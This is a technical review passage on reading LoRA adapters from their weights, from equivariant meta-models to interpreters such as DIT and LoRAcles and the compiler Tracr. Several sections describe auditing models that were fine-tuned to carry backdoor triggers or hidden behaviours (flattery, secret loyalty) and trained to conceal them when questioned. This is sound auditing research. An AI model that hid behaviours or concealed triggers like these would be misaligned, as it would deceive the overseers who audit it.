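Many pairs of factors B and A give the same update BA. For any invertible matrix M of the right size,

(BM)(M⁻¹A) = BA

so replacing B with BM and A with M⁻¹A leaves the fine-tuned model exactly as it was. Attention heads have the same kind of symmetry, which Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, built into a meta-model for whole language models. For an adapter of rank 16, M has 256 entries that can vary, and each weight matrix that the adapter modifies has its own M.

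With rank 1, M is a single non-zero number. Let B be the column (2, 1) and A the row (3, 4):

| Version | B | A | Rows of BA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | (3, 4) | (6, 8) and (3, 4) |
| M = 10 | (20, 10) | (0.3, 0.4) | (6, 8) and (3, 4) |
| M = −1 | (−2, −1) | (−3, −4) | (6, 8) and (3, 4) |
| Only A negated | (2, 1) | (−3, −4) | (−6, −8) and (−3, −4) |

The first three versions give the same update, and the last gives its opposite. But if a classifier compares the stored numbers, the original is closer to its opposite (a distance of 10) than to the version with M = −1 (a distance of 11). A linear classifier without a constant term also gives opposite answers for the original and the M = −1 version, because negating every stored number negates the score.

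Training usually starts with a random A and a B of zeros, so the factors it produces depend partly on the random seed. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) reports that importance scores for an adapter's rank components also depend on the choice of factors, unless the researcher computes the scores from the product of A and B or first puts the factors in a fixed form.

### Equivariant layers for adapters

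Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on LoRAs*, compared five meta-models. The simplest is an MLP that takes the raw factors as input. A second rotates each adapter's factors to match a reference adapter before applying the MLP, which removes rotations but not the other changes that M can make. A third uses only the singular values of BA, which are the same for every factorization but don't distinguish an update from its negative. A fourth uses the full product BA, which is also the same for every factorization and does distinguish the two, but is a far larger input.

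The fifth, GL-net, avoids forming the full product. Its equivariant layers multiply B from the left by a learned matrix Φ and A from the right by a learned matrix Ψ. Since M acts on the other side of each factor, BM becomes ΦBM and M⁻¹A becomes M⁻¹AΨ. Putterman and colleagues prove that every equivariant linear layer for adapters has this form. The next step multiplies the two results:

(ΦBM)(M⁻¹AΨ) = ΦBAΨ

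M cancels, so the result is invariant. In the rank-1 example, let Φ be the row (1, 2) and Ψ the column (1, 1). The original factors give 4 × 7 = 28, the version with M = 10 gives 40 × 0.7 = 28, and the opposite update gives −28. In practice, Φ and Ψ shrink each update to about 32 by 32 numbers, which an MLP uses to make the prediction.

The researchers trained 3,900 Stable Diffusion adapters on photographs of individual celebrities and 2,046 on different combinations of ten object classes. They also trained 2,000 adapters for a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on science questions, each time using a random selection from 19 sources. The meta-models had to predict facial attributes, the object classes, the number of classes, the question sources, and accuracy on a science test:

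| Input or design | Facial attributes | Object classes | Number of classes | Question sources | Test accuracy (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw factors | 72.4% | 49.6% | 20.9% | 51.6% | 0.107 |
| Rotated factors | 87.2% | 87.8% | 35.2% | 55.0% | 0.965 |
| Singular values | 77.3% | 65.6% | 73.1% | 55.1% | 0.983 |
| Full product | 89.1% | 88.9% | 31.6% | 62.5% | 0.981 |
| GL-net | 91.3% | 90.4% | 46.8% | 60.5% | 0.987 |

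Singular values leave out the directions in which an adapter changes each matrix. Identifying the classes required those directions, but singular values alone were nearly enough to predict test accuracy, probably because the adapters were trained with different settings, which affect the size of the update.

GL-net seems to have counted classes by recognizing each one separately. If it is right about each of ten classes 90.4% of the time, its errors are independent, and it misses a class as often as it wrongly detects one, then adding up its answers would give the correct count about 46% of the time. Its actual score was 46.8%. The singular-value model was much better at counting, although it could not reliably identify which classes were present.

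GL-net can also take adapters of different ranks. After training on rank-4 adapters, it predicted facial attributes well for most ranks from 1 to 32, with a noticeable drop at rank 1. The singular-value model did not transfer as well.

### A canonical form

Another solution is to convert every adapter to a standard form before the meta-model processes it. W2T (Weight-to-Token), which Han and colleagues introduced in 2026, splits BA into the same components σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ that the backdoor monitor in *Watch the Weights* uses. This singular value decomposition depends only on the product, so it does not matter which factors the adapter stores. To avoid multiplying out BA, W2T first applies a QR decomposition, which writes a tall matrix as a matrix Q with perpendicular columns of length one times a small square matrix R. With B = Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ = Q₂R₂, the update is

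BA = Q₁(R₁R₂ᵀ)Q₂ᵀ

For a rank-8 adapter, the matrix in brackets is only 8 by 8. Its singular values are those of BA, and multiplying its singular directions by Q₁ and Q₂ gives the vectors u and v. In the researchers' test, this method took 0.8 milliseconds, compared with 73 milliseconds for decomposing the full update.

For rank 1, the method separates length from direction. In the example, B has length 2.24 and A has length 5, so σ, the product of the lengths, is 11.2. The directions are u = (0.89, 0.45) and v = (0.6, 0.8). With M = 10, the lengths become 22.4 and 0.5, but σ and the directions stay the same.

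The signs remain ambiguous, because negating both u and v leaves their product unchanged. W2T handles this with a fixed sign rule. For example, a rule could negate both vectors whenever the entry of u with the largest absolute value is negative. Rules like this can separate very similar updates. If u were (0.71, −0.70), it would stay the same, but (0.70, −0.71) would become (−0.70, 0.71).

Equal singular values cause a further ambiguity. If σ₁ = σ₂, rotating u₁ and u₂ together with v₁ and v₂ gives other valid decompositions. W2T always uses the same numerical procedure and ordering, but these don't necessarily select the same rotation for every pair of factors. Exact ties are unlikely after training, but near ties are more of a concern because a small change in the update can rotate the directions considerably. GL-net avoids both problems because it uses only the product. Still, when Han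 and colleagues applied random matrices M to their adapters, W2T's codes hardly changed and its predictions remained consistent.

W2T turns each component into a token by combining u and v, then using σ to rescale and shift the result. One transformer processes the tokens from each weight matrix and averages them, giving more weight to components with larger singular values. A second transformer takes the results from all the matrices, labeled by layer and type, and combines them into one vector for the whole adapter.

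### W2T's collections and results

Han and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters for Stable Diffusion and for Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion parameters:

| Collection | Adapters | Training data for each adapter | What the meta-model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 10,177 | 21 images of one person | 40 facial attributes |
| Birds | 11,788 | One photograph | 312 attributes of the bird |
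| Emotions | 20,000 | One short text | 28 emotions |
| ARC-Easy | 10,000 | The full set of science questions, with varying training settings | Accuracy on the test questions |
| Retrieval | 1,296, plus 600 queries | One of four language tasks | Which adapters share the query's task |

In the first four collections, 80% of the adapters were for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The face collection has one adapter per person, so nobody appears in more than one of these sets. Grävinghoff and colleagues drew their adapters from a public set of 64,974 that covers only 9,256 people, and split them by adapter, so the same person could appear in both training and testing. The bird collection has a milder version of this problem because it covers 200 species with about 59 photographs each. A meta-model could recognize a species and infer many of the attributes from that.

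The comparison included GL-net and three ordinary encoders that take the raw factors as input. For attributes, the table gives the AUC, where guessing scores 0.5:

| Encoder | Faces | Birds | Emotions | Average error on ARC-Easy accuracy | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.516 | 0.478 | 0.494 | 1.29 points | 0.278 |
| CNN | 0.607 | 0.502 | 0.518 | 0.89 points | 0.245 |
| Vision transformer | 0.491 | 0.504 | 0.498 | 0.77 points | 0.253 |
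| GL-net | 0.895 | 0.698 | 0.478 | 0.43 points | 0.440 |
| W2T | 0.896 | 0.737 | 0.613 | 0.32 points | 0.657 |

The raw-factor encoders did little better than guessing on most attributes. Removing the canonical form from W2T also caused a much larger drop on faces than removing either transformer, so accounting for the symmetry explains most of the improvement. W2T and GL-net were almost equal on faces, and W2T was better on birds. Emotions remained difficult even for W2T, probably because training on a single short text for at most four epochs leaves little trace in the weights.

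W2T predicted accuracy on ARC-Easy very well, but the comparison didn't include a model that uses only singular values. Putterman and colleagues found that such a model did almost as well as GL-net on a similar task, so W2T's low error doesn't show that it needed its more detailed input.

For retrieval, Han and colleagues took the encoder trained to predict ARC-Easy accuracy and ranked the 1,296 adapters by how similar their vectors were to a query adapter's. The score, NDCG, is 1 if the top ten all have the query's task, and mistakes near the top lower it more. Each task accounts for about a quarter of the adapters, so a random order would score about 0.25. W2T averaged 0.657, but its scores varied widely by task. It scored 0.99 on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of questions from the same source as ARC-Easy, 0.88 on programming and 0.51 on yes-or-no questions, but only 0.25 on mathematics,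 where directly comparing the raw factors scored 0.33.

The query adapters were trained on between 1 and 256 examples. The top result was an adapter for the same task 38% of the time when the query adapter was trained on one example, 63% with eight and 71% with 256. Someone with a few examples of a task could therefore quickly train an adapter and use it to search for better ones.

W2T also worked on adapters for a closely related base model. After training on face adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4, it had an AUC of 0.892 on adapters for version 1.5, compared with 0.893 when trained on version 1.5 adapters.

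### Raw factors with more data

A classifier can work from the raw factors if it has enough examples. Duszenko and Bielak trained 100,000 rank-1 adapters for Stable Diffusion on pictures from ten categories, such as dogs and cars. An MLP that took the raw factors as input identified the category 16% of the time with a collection of 1,000 adapters, 66% with 10,000 and 93% with 50,000. At rank 1, the factors of each matrix are ambiguous only up to a single scale factor, which probably makes this easier than it would be at higher ranks.

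These scores may overstate how much the classifier learned about the pictures, because it may have partly detected the category's name. The prompt used to train each adapter named its category, and the most informative layers were those that process the prompt. With 1,000 adapters, a classifier using only one of these layers reached 97% accuracy.

Duszenko and Bielak also detected adapters trained on sexually explicit images with 98% accuracy, without generating any pictures. But they had only 160 adapters, about 32 of them for testing, and they picked the best layer by its results in the evaluation, so accuracy on new adapters could be considerably lower.

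### Asking questions instead

Adapters can also be classified by the answers they give. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, trained 100 adapters for a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained half on questions and answers about subjects such as health and sport, and the other half on data that was 10% to 100% about politics. The classifier had to identify the adapters trained on political data.

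The researchers asked every adapted model the same questions and converted the answers into vectors with a text-embedding model. They measured the distance between each pair of models across all the answers, placed the models in an eight-dimensional space that preserved these distances, and trained an ordinary classifier on the positions. With questions about politics, a set of decision trees was 70% accurate after one question, 80% after ten and 88% after fifty.

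An investigator who doesn't know which questions to ask can choose them at random. If each question is uninformative with probability ρ, the chance that m questions are all uninformative is ρᵐ. Helm and colleagues estimated ρ at 0.48 for this task, so ten random questions would all be uninformative less than once in 1,000 attempts. They also found useful questions automatically, by checking which ones produced the largest systematic differences between the labelled models. However, asking more questions can't make up for having too few labelled models.

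Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, compared weights and answers directly, using 36 adapters trained on 18 datasets from five domains, such as medicine and code. The classifier had to name the domain of an adapter whose dataset was absent from its training set:

| Input | Correct domain | Correct dataset, when it was in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics | 42% | 100% |
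| Hidden-layer responses | 61% | 100% |
| Answers | 64% | 94% |
| Guessing | 20% | 6% |

The answers came from 200 neutral prompts, such as a request to describe a morning routine. They predicted the domain better than the weight statistics did. When the rank changed, the answers identified the domain of eight out of ten adapters and the weight statistics only three. However, this was a weak test of the weights because Rane used only their norms and singular values, not their directions. With so few datasets, the 42% is also statistically compatible with guessing.

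Xu, Sethi and colleagues (2025), in *Delta Activations*, likewise found that hidden-layer responses grouped adapters by domain much better than raw factors did. But they used only one dataset per domain, so the grouping may reflect the dataset rather than the domain. They also didn't remove the factorization ambiguity from the raw factors. Neither study tested GL-net or W2T, so the results don't show that responses are generally better than weights for classifying adapters.

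A model's answers are a sensible first choice for classifying its adapter when the property affects ordinary behaviour and the model takes little compute to run. They are the only choice when the weights are unavailable. Weights are more useful when nobody knows what to ask the model, as with backdoors. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues detected backdoored adapters from 20 numbers summarizing the singular value decompositions of the adapters' weight updates.

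Classifying adapters from their weights is also useful when running the model is undesirable or takes a lot of computation. To measure how well one image adapter followed its prompts, Putterman and colleagues had to run the image network 660 times, while GL-net estimated the score in a single pass. A repository could screen for adapters that produce harmful images in the same way, without generating the images. In both approaches, the classifier can only recognize properties labelled in its training collection. Free-text descriptions of adapters could remove this restriction.

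## Describing a fine-tune in natural language

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines a general task called WeightDiffQA. The input is a base model, a fine-tuned version of it, and a question about how the two differ, and the output is an answer in natural language.

Methods in most interpretability research are hard to score because nobody knows the correct explanation. To test a method that describes fine-tunes, researchers can choose the description first, such as "Harry Potter", and then fine-tune a model to match it. The chosen description may still be incomplete, because training can also change the model in unintended ways.

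Some methods convert the weight difference between the base and fine-tuned models into input for a separate language model, which answers questions about the fine-tune without the fine-tuned model being run. Other methods run the fine-tuned model with a small extra adapter that makes it describe itself. Both kinds need the weights, unlike Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, which answer questions about the vectors inside a running model.

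### Diff Interpretation Tuning

Goel and colleagues introduced Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), which trains a single LoRA adapter to make many different fine-tuned models describe themselves. Let M₁ to Mₙ be fine-tunes of one base model M, let q be a question such as "What topic have you been trained on?", and let yᵢ be the correct answer for Mᵢ. Training adds the same adapter A to every fine-tune and minimizes

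(1/n) Σᵢ −log P(yᵢ | q, Mᵢ + A)

Only A changes during training. To examine a new fine-tune of M, an investigator adds A to it and asks the question.

This looks like questioning a model rather than reading its weights, but the two are hard to separate. If ΔW is the weight difference, then

(M + A) + ΔW = (M + ΔW) + A

The left side describes an interpreter, M + A, that takes ΔW as input by adding it to its own weights. The right side describes the fine-tuned model with an extra adapter. DIT therefore fits the definition of a meta-model, although it has to run the fine-tuned model to get an answer. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter mainly interprets the weights or the activations they produce.

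DIT was tested on two kinds of fine-tune. In the first test, each of 4,760 rank-1 adapters made a model answer like a fan of one topic, such as the NBA, when the user's message began with a particular code, and behave normally otherwise. DIT was trained on 4,660 of these adapters, then tested on naming the topics of the other 100 without being given their codes.

In the second test, each of 8,860 adapters was trained on 100 invented news stories about one event. DIT had to generate the headline the stories were based on, although no story contained it as a sentence. This test also held out 100 adapters.

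A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 by their similarity to the truth. For example, "Jazz Education" scored 3 when the topic was "Jazz Documentaries". These are the averages for a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters:

| Method | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| DIT trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| DIT trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| The question without DIT | 1.21 | 1.00 |

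Asking the fine-tuned models 20 ordinary questions and guessing the topic from their answers scored only 1.38. Adding the correct code to those questions brought the score close to DIT's, so DIT found roughly what an investigator who already knew the trigger could find. DIT also worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, scoring 4.66 and 4.58 for two versions.

However, DIT barely transferred from one kind of fine-tune to the other. Goel and colleagues attribute this to small and uniform training sets.

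DIT also failed to identify the triggers. When Goel and colleagues trained it to state the three-digit code instead of the topic, it got none of the 100 test codes right on any of five base models. They suggest that naming a behaviour may only require activating it, while naming a trigger requires working backwards from whatever detects it. They compare working backwards to inverting a hash function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and acknowledge that their explanation is partly speculative.

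### Models that hide their behaviour

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test built from 56 fine-tunes of Llama 3.3 70B. Each fine-tune has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways. One used 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other used 40,000 invented documents that described it.

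Many of these models readily revealed their behaviour when asked. The researchers therefore collected the revealing answers and rewrote them without the disclosure. They then trained half of the models further only to imitate the rewritten answers, and for the other half they also penalized the original ones. Combining the two ways of teaching a behaviour with these two ways of suppressing disclosure gives four models per behaviour. A second set of models uses Qwen3-14B as the base.

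In the standard test, a language-model agent investigates a model and makes ten guesses, succeeding if any of them is correct. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the models. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another language model to write many text openings, which the model under investigation then continued outside the usual chat format.

An untrained baseline, like the backdoor monitor of Zhong and Raghunathan, uses the singular directions of the weight difference. It keeps only the largest component of each matrix, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ. The resulting model then answers 15 questions about its unusual traits, and an agent makes ten guesses from the answers.

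This succeeded for 85–98% of the AuditBench models trained on documents, but only 18–38% of those trained on conversations. One possible explanation, which nobody has verified, is that the largest component contains the hidden behaviour and the smaller ones contain the effects of the training against disclosure. Before that training, the document-trained models revealed their behaviour 59% of the time and the conversation-trained models 10.5%, so undoing that training would help mostly with the first group.

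AuditBench also suits the baseline because each model has only one hidden behaviour. On a different model, which had 52 implanted habits, the largest component revealed none and the three largest revealed only three.

### Training DIT on more behaviours

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) expanded DIT to several hundred fine-tunes in eight categories, including backdoors, rare quirks and harmful roleplay. It also added a training stage that favours accurate descriptions over inaccurate ones. The agent's success rate on AuditBench was 59% with the resulting adapter as a tool. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best method, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for text completion, so it is unclear how much better the new adapter is.

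More varied training helped mainly with familiar kinds of behaviour. In an experiment on Qwen3-14B, increasing the number of training categories from one to seven raised accuracy on new behaviours in those categories from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, accuracy rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off.

When Shenoy and colleagues applied the adapter to models with no implanted behaviour, it also tended to describe behaviours from its own training set. A correct answer about a model known to have a hidden behaviour is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because the adapter might have given a similar answer for a model without one.

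Memorization partly explains the weak transfer. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) trained the same kind of adapter on 520 fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B. After 300 steps, it had been trained on each fine-tune about 18 times and its training loss was below 0.01, but its AuditBench score had stopped improving. They created more examples by averaging the weights of two fine-tunes and combining their descriptions, which can only recombine behaviours already in the collection. The added examples raised the share of correct answers by 4.7 percentage points, to about 20%, but the gain was only 0.36 points on document-trained models whose revealing answers had been penalized.

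### LoRAcles

*LoRAcles* (De Schamphelaere, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) introduced language models that take the weights of a LoRA adapter as input and answer questions about it, without running the fine-tuned model. To get enough training data, the researchers trained each adapter on a small set of documents from ordinary pretraining data instead of designing behaviours by hand. They then trained the interpreter to answer questions about those documents from the adapter's weights. This training is self-supervised because the documents supply the answers.

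The public model card *LoRAcle* describes an interpreter built on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters and trained on about 13,400 rank-16 adapters. For matrices that take token vectors as input, the method first computes ΔWᵀΔW from the update ΔW = BA. The main eigenvectors of this matrix are the input directions on which the update has the greatest effect. For matrices that write back into the token vectors, the method uses ΔWΔWᵀ, which gives output directions.

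Sixteen directions from each of seven kinds of matrix in 48 layers make 5,376 directions. Each has 2,048 numbers, the same length as the model's own token vectors. The interpreter's prompt contains one placeholder token per direction, followed by the question. Early in the network, the method adds each direction v to the vector h of its placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖·v/‖v‖

The rest of the network processes these altered vectors like any others. The interpreter is the base model with its own rank-256 adapter, and training adjusts only that adapter.

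In the rank-1 example from the previous section, B = (2, 1) and A = (3, 4), so ΔWᵀΔW has the rows (45, 60) and (60, 80), and its main direction is (0.6, 0.8). If a placeholder's vector is (0, 5), which has length 5, the new vector is (0, 5) + 5·(0.6, 0.8) = (3, 9).

Every factorization of an update gives the same ΔWᵀΔW, so the choice of factors doesn't affect the directions. But −ΔW also gives the same matrix, so an adapter and its negation produce identical tokens and the interpreter cannot distinguish them, even though one might strengthen a behavior that the other suppresses. W2T avoids this by keeping the input and output directions of each component together. The formula for h′ also discards the sizes of the singular values and keeps only their order.

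A wrong-weights control tested whether the interpreter really used the adapter. The model card lists its average loss on the correct answers for 181 adapters that were not in the training set:

| Directions given to the interpreter | Loss |
|---|---|
| From the correct adapter | 1.80 |
| Random noise | 2.49 |
| From another adapter | 2.68 |

The correct directions made each token of the answer about twice as likely, on average, as noise did (e^0.69 ≈ 2). Another adapter's directions were worse than noise, presumably because they led the interpreter to describe that adapter. The interpreter's answers usually get the topic right but can attach a fact to the wrong person or thing.

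### LoRAcles on AuditBench

De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained LoRAcles for Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.3 70B and report the best results so far on AuditBench. *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)*, a public model card from the project by the Hugging Face user ceselder, gives results for six answers about each of the 56 Qwen models. At least one answer was correct for 48.2% of the models, but only 13.1% of all the answers were correct. An investigator would not know which ones they were.

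The 48.2% is probably optimistic too, because ceselder chose the checkpoint with the highest AuditBench score. A second evaluation of the same checkpoint, also with 32 directions per matrix, gave 35.7%. Using only the largest direction gave 8.9%. Loosely worded descriptions of the true behaviours could also inflate scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5. An earlier version of the interpreter scored 0%, and its loss was about the same with the correct adapter as with another one, so the control was right to indicate a failure.

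These figures aren't comparable with the 59% for introspection adapters, because that result comes from an agent that investigates each model at length and makes ten guesses. The share of correct answers is a closer comparison. It is 13.1% for this LoRAcle and 15–20% for the adapters of Boëlle and colleagues. Both used Qwen3-14B, but with different questions and judges.

Another card, *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras*, shows how results changed with the number of training adapters:

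| Training adapters | AuditBench models with at least one correct answer | Correct answers on AuditBench | Correct answers about triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 14.3% | 4.8% | 15.0% |
| 5,000 | 25.0% | 8.3% | 8.8% |
| 7,500 | 19.6% | 7.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 23.2% | 8.9% | 6.2% |
| 25,000 | 30.4% | 9.8% | 6.2% |

AuditBench scores rose overall, though not steadily. The largest run also had five times as many training steps as the smallest, so part of the improvement may come from longer training. De Schamphelaere and colleagues found that performance improved smoothly up to 100,000 adapters, but they say the method may need refinement to go further.

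The trigger scores fell, but they come from only 20 models. De Schamphelaere and colleagues nevertheless describe LoRAcles as the first tool with non-trivial performance at stating semantic triggers, which depend on the meaning of a message rather than an exact string. This is consistent with DIT's failure on three-digit codes, since a trigger such as a subject of conversation has many related words and ideas that could leave a trace in the weights, while an arbitrary number has few.

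LoRAcles can also describe some behaviours of models fine-tuned without LoRA. However, they often hallucinate, and they currently describe only the most prominent changes. This limits their use for auditing, because in practice a fine-tune may teach a model many things at once, and a dangerous behaviour could be among the least prominent.

### Recovering a whole document

In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tried to recover an entire document from an adapter. The documents were agent skills, which are instructions for a class of tasks such as reviewing code. A hypernetwork had converted each skill into an adapter for Qwen3-8B. The researchers used 11,000 skills for training and 37 for testing.

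Each recovered document's score was its coverage of the original's key instructions, with a partly stated instruction counting as half. For example, if the original has ten key instructions and the recovered version fully states three and partly states two, its coverage is 40%.

The soft-prompt writer compresses the adapter's weights into a few learned vectors and puts them in front of a language model's prompt. The instruction writer instead receives keywords from the main directions of the update and 30 lines of text that another encoder retrieves from the training documents. The Executing Writer resembles DIT. It attaches the adapter to its base model, adds a second, small trained adapter, and has the combined model write the document.

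| Method | Runs the adapter | Coverage | Coverage with a wrong adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the most similar training document | No | 26.9% | – |
| Instruction writer | No | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| Soft-prompt writer | No | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| Executing Writer, adapter only | Yes | 38.7% | 1.5% |
| Executing Writer, adapter and retrieved text | Yes | 43.7% | 1.3% |

The soft-prompt writer scores about as well as the instruction writer, but its score hardly changes when the control replaces the adapter. Nearly all of its coverage must therefore come from the keywords and retrieved lines it also receives. Copying a similar document works well only when one exists. Its coverage fell to 15.3% on the 30 test skills without near-copies in the training data, while the Executing Writer still recovered 37–40%.

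Swadha and colleagues also measured how much each method's loss on the original document rose when it was given a wrong adapter. For the soft-prompt writer, the loss rose from 1.220 to 1.221 per token, which over a 1,000-token document is 1,000 × 0.001/ln 2, or about one bit. Identifying one of the 11,000 skills would take 13.4 bits. For the Executing Writer, the difference was over 5,000 bits, but a wrong adapter points it towards another document. The correct adapter supplied about 2,000 bits compared with using no adapter.

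The weights contained much more than one bit about each skill. For each of the 37 test skills, the encoder that retrieves text could pick the correct document from 237 candidates.

### Adapters trained only on behaviour

The Executing Writer worked best on adapters that had learned to recite their documents, with 92% coverage on 37 such adapters of rank 64. But most fine-tuning teaches a model how to respond without training it to repeat a description of that behaviour.

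To test this case, Swadha and colleagues trained adapters for 41 skills to imitate a model that had the document in its prompt. The adapters learned from the answers and never had to produce the document. The Executing Writers recovered only 1–2% of the instructions, less than the 8.3% they recovered with a wrong adapter. That 8.3% probably comes from wording that many of the documents share.

The adapters had nevertheless learned useful behaviour, since they provided about half the improvement that came from putting the original document in the prompt. In a smaller experiment, a writer trained on 45 such adapters recovered about 7%.

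The next experiment used an agent that ran the base and adapted models, compared their actions, and wrote instructions from the differences. On a text game about household tasks, the instructions raised the base model's success rate from 25% to 58%. But instructions written with a wrong adapter raised it to 52%, so the agent could have worked out most of the instructions without the correct adapter.

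Having the adapter helped the agent more when the adapter's behaviour was arbitrary. Two further adapters had each learned a different unnecessary habit, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move. When the agent had one of these adapters, its instructions included that adapter's habit in 10 of 12 sessions and never included the other's. When it had only the base model or examples of play, its instructions included neither habit.

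### Why the findings seem to disagree

LoRAcles answer questions from weights alone, while the soft-prompt writer made almost no use of them. In the published controls, replacing the correct adapter with another raised the loss by 0.88 per token for the 30-billion-parameter LoRAcle and by 0.001 for the soft-prompt writer. Nobody has tested both on the same adapters, and several differences between the studies could explain much of the gap.

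The control for the one-bit result apparently replaced the adapter but kept the keywords and retrieved lines, which already came from the correct weights. The result therefore measures only what the learned vectors added to that text, which supplied about 180 bits per 1,000 tokens by itself. A LoRAcle has no such text and has to get the topic from the directions, so training pushes it harder to use them. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the retrieved text left out most of the instructions, and the learned vectors could have supplied some of these.

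The readers also receive the weights in different forms. The soft-prompt writer uses a new encoder that must learn to translate weights into a few useful vectors. A LoRAcle feeds thousands of directions, almost unchanged, into a copy of the base model they came from, which may already associate some of them with particular words or ideas.

The amount of data alone cannot explain the difference. The 30-billion-parameter LoRAcle learned from about 13,400 adapters, only slightly more than the 11,000 in the study by Swadha and colleagues. The soft-prompt writer could also use the weights when it had only eight skills to learn, which suggests that the difficulty was in learning a general rule.

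The kind of adapter may matter more. The updates in the hypernetwork's adapters for different skills had an average cosine similarity of 0.88, and only 11.6% of their energy (the sum of their squared entries) was specific to a skill. It may therefore be hard to tell from their largest directions which skill an adapter contains. The LoRAcles instead learned from adapters trained separately on different documents.

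LoRAcles are sensitive to such differences too. In *LoL LoRAcle v1*, ceselder applied one to adapters for ordinary language tasks, such as translation. Its loss fell from 4.09 to 1.32 after further training on 1,130 of these adapters, though part of the improvement may come from learning the answer format.

Finally, the studies set different standards for a good description. A LoRAcle could correctly answer "This adapter teaches code review" and still cover almost none of the instructions in a document about code review. If it recognizes the subject but confuses the details, it can do well on questions about topics even though it cannot reconstruct the document.

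## Decompiling transformers compiled from known programs

A decompiler takes a transformer's weights and produces a program that describes the network. A description in words can be correct without fully explaining how the network works. A program is more exact, because anyone can run it and compare its outputs with the network's.

Training a decompiler requires many thousands of transformers with known programs. Researchers have reverse-engineered only a few trained transformers by hand, so they compile programs into weights instead. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) introduced the compiler that made this possible. It takes programs written in RASP, a small language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in 2021 around the operations of a transformer. It produces a compiled transformer, whose weights come from the compiler rather than training.

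### The operations of RASP

A RASP program works on sequences. It starts with two of them, the input tokens and their positions. For the input "hello", "tokens" is (h, e, l, l, o) and "indices" is (0, 1, 2, 3, 4). Each line applies one operation and stores the result as a new variable. Tracr's version of the language has five operations:

| Operation | What it does | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
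| Map | Applies a function to every entry of a sequence | MLP |
| Sequence map | Combines two sequences entry by entry | MLP |
| Select | Compares two sequences and marks which pairs of entries pass a test | Scores of an attention head |
| Aggregate | Averages the selected entries at each position | Rest of the attention head, sometimes with an MLP |
| Selector width | Counts the selected entries at each position | Attention head and MLP |

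For example, select can compare the indices (0, 1, 2) with the numbers (1, 0, 2) using "less than". The first position selects the indices below 1, the second selects none because no index is below 0, and the third selects those below 2. The result is a table with the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). If aggregate applies this table to the sequence (10, 20, 30), the first position receives 10, the second receives 0 because it selected nothing, and the third receives 15, the average of 10 and 20.

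These operations are enough to sort a list of distinct numbers. For the list (30, 10, 20), select marks the numbers smaller than each entry, and selector width counts them, giving (2, 0, 1). A second select matches these counts with the indices, and aggregate moves 10 to position 0, 20 to position 1 and 30 to position 2.

### From a program to weights

A histogram program replaces every token with the number of times it occurs, so "hello" becomes (1, 1, 2, 2, 1). It has two lines:

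```
same = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
hist = selector_width(same)
```

Tracr first builds a graph of which variables depend on which. It then lists every value each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed. It uses these lists to reserve separate entries in the token vectors for each variable. If the vocabulary is h, e, l and o, four entries record the token as a one-hot encoding, so h is (1, 0, 0, 0) and l is (0, 0, 1, 0). Other entries hold the position, a constant 1 and, later, the count.

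Next, Tracr translates each operation into an attention head or an MLP and places it in a layer after those that compute its inputs. Operations that don't depend on each other can share a layer. Finally, Tracr fills in the weight matrices.

The first line of the histogram program becomes the scores of an attention head. The head's matrix M has a 4 by 4 block for the tokens, with 100 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so two tokens score 100 if they are the same and 0 if they differ. Tracr also puts a start token before every input and, for this operation, gives it a score of 100 with every token. Softmax raises e to each score, so a score of 100 gets more than 10⁴³ times the weight of a score of 0. The start token and the matching tokens therefore share the attention equally, and the other tokens receive practically none.

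The head passes on a 1 from the start token and a 0 from every other token. If w tokens match, its output is x = 1/(1 + w):

| Token | h | e | l | l | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching tokens, w | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Output of the head, x | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Output of the MLP | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The MLP has to recover the count, w = 1/x − 1. ReLU neurons cannot divide, but x can only be 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so the MLP just needs to recognize which of these values it has received. In a simplified version of Tracr's design, two neurons form a step at a threshold t:

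s(x) = ReLU(100(x − t) + 1) − ReLU(100(x − t))

This is 1 when x is above t, and 0 when x is at least 0.01 below t. Subtracting a step at 0.42 from a step at 0.29 gives 1 for x = 1/3 and 0 for every other possible value. The second layer of the MLP does this subtraction and writes the result into the entry that means "the count is 2". Similar pairs of steps handle the other counts.

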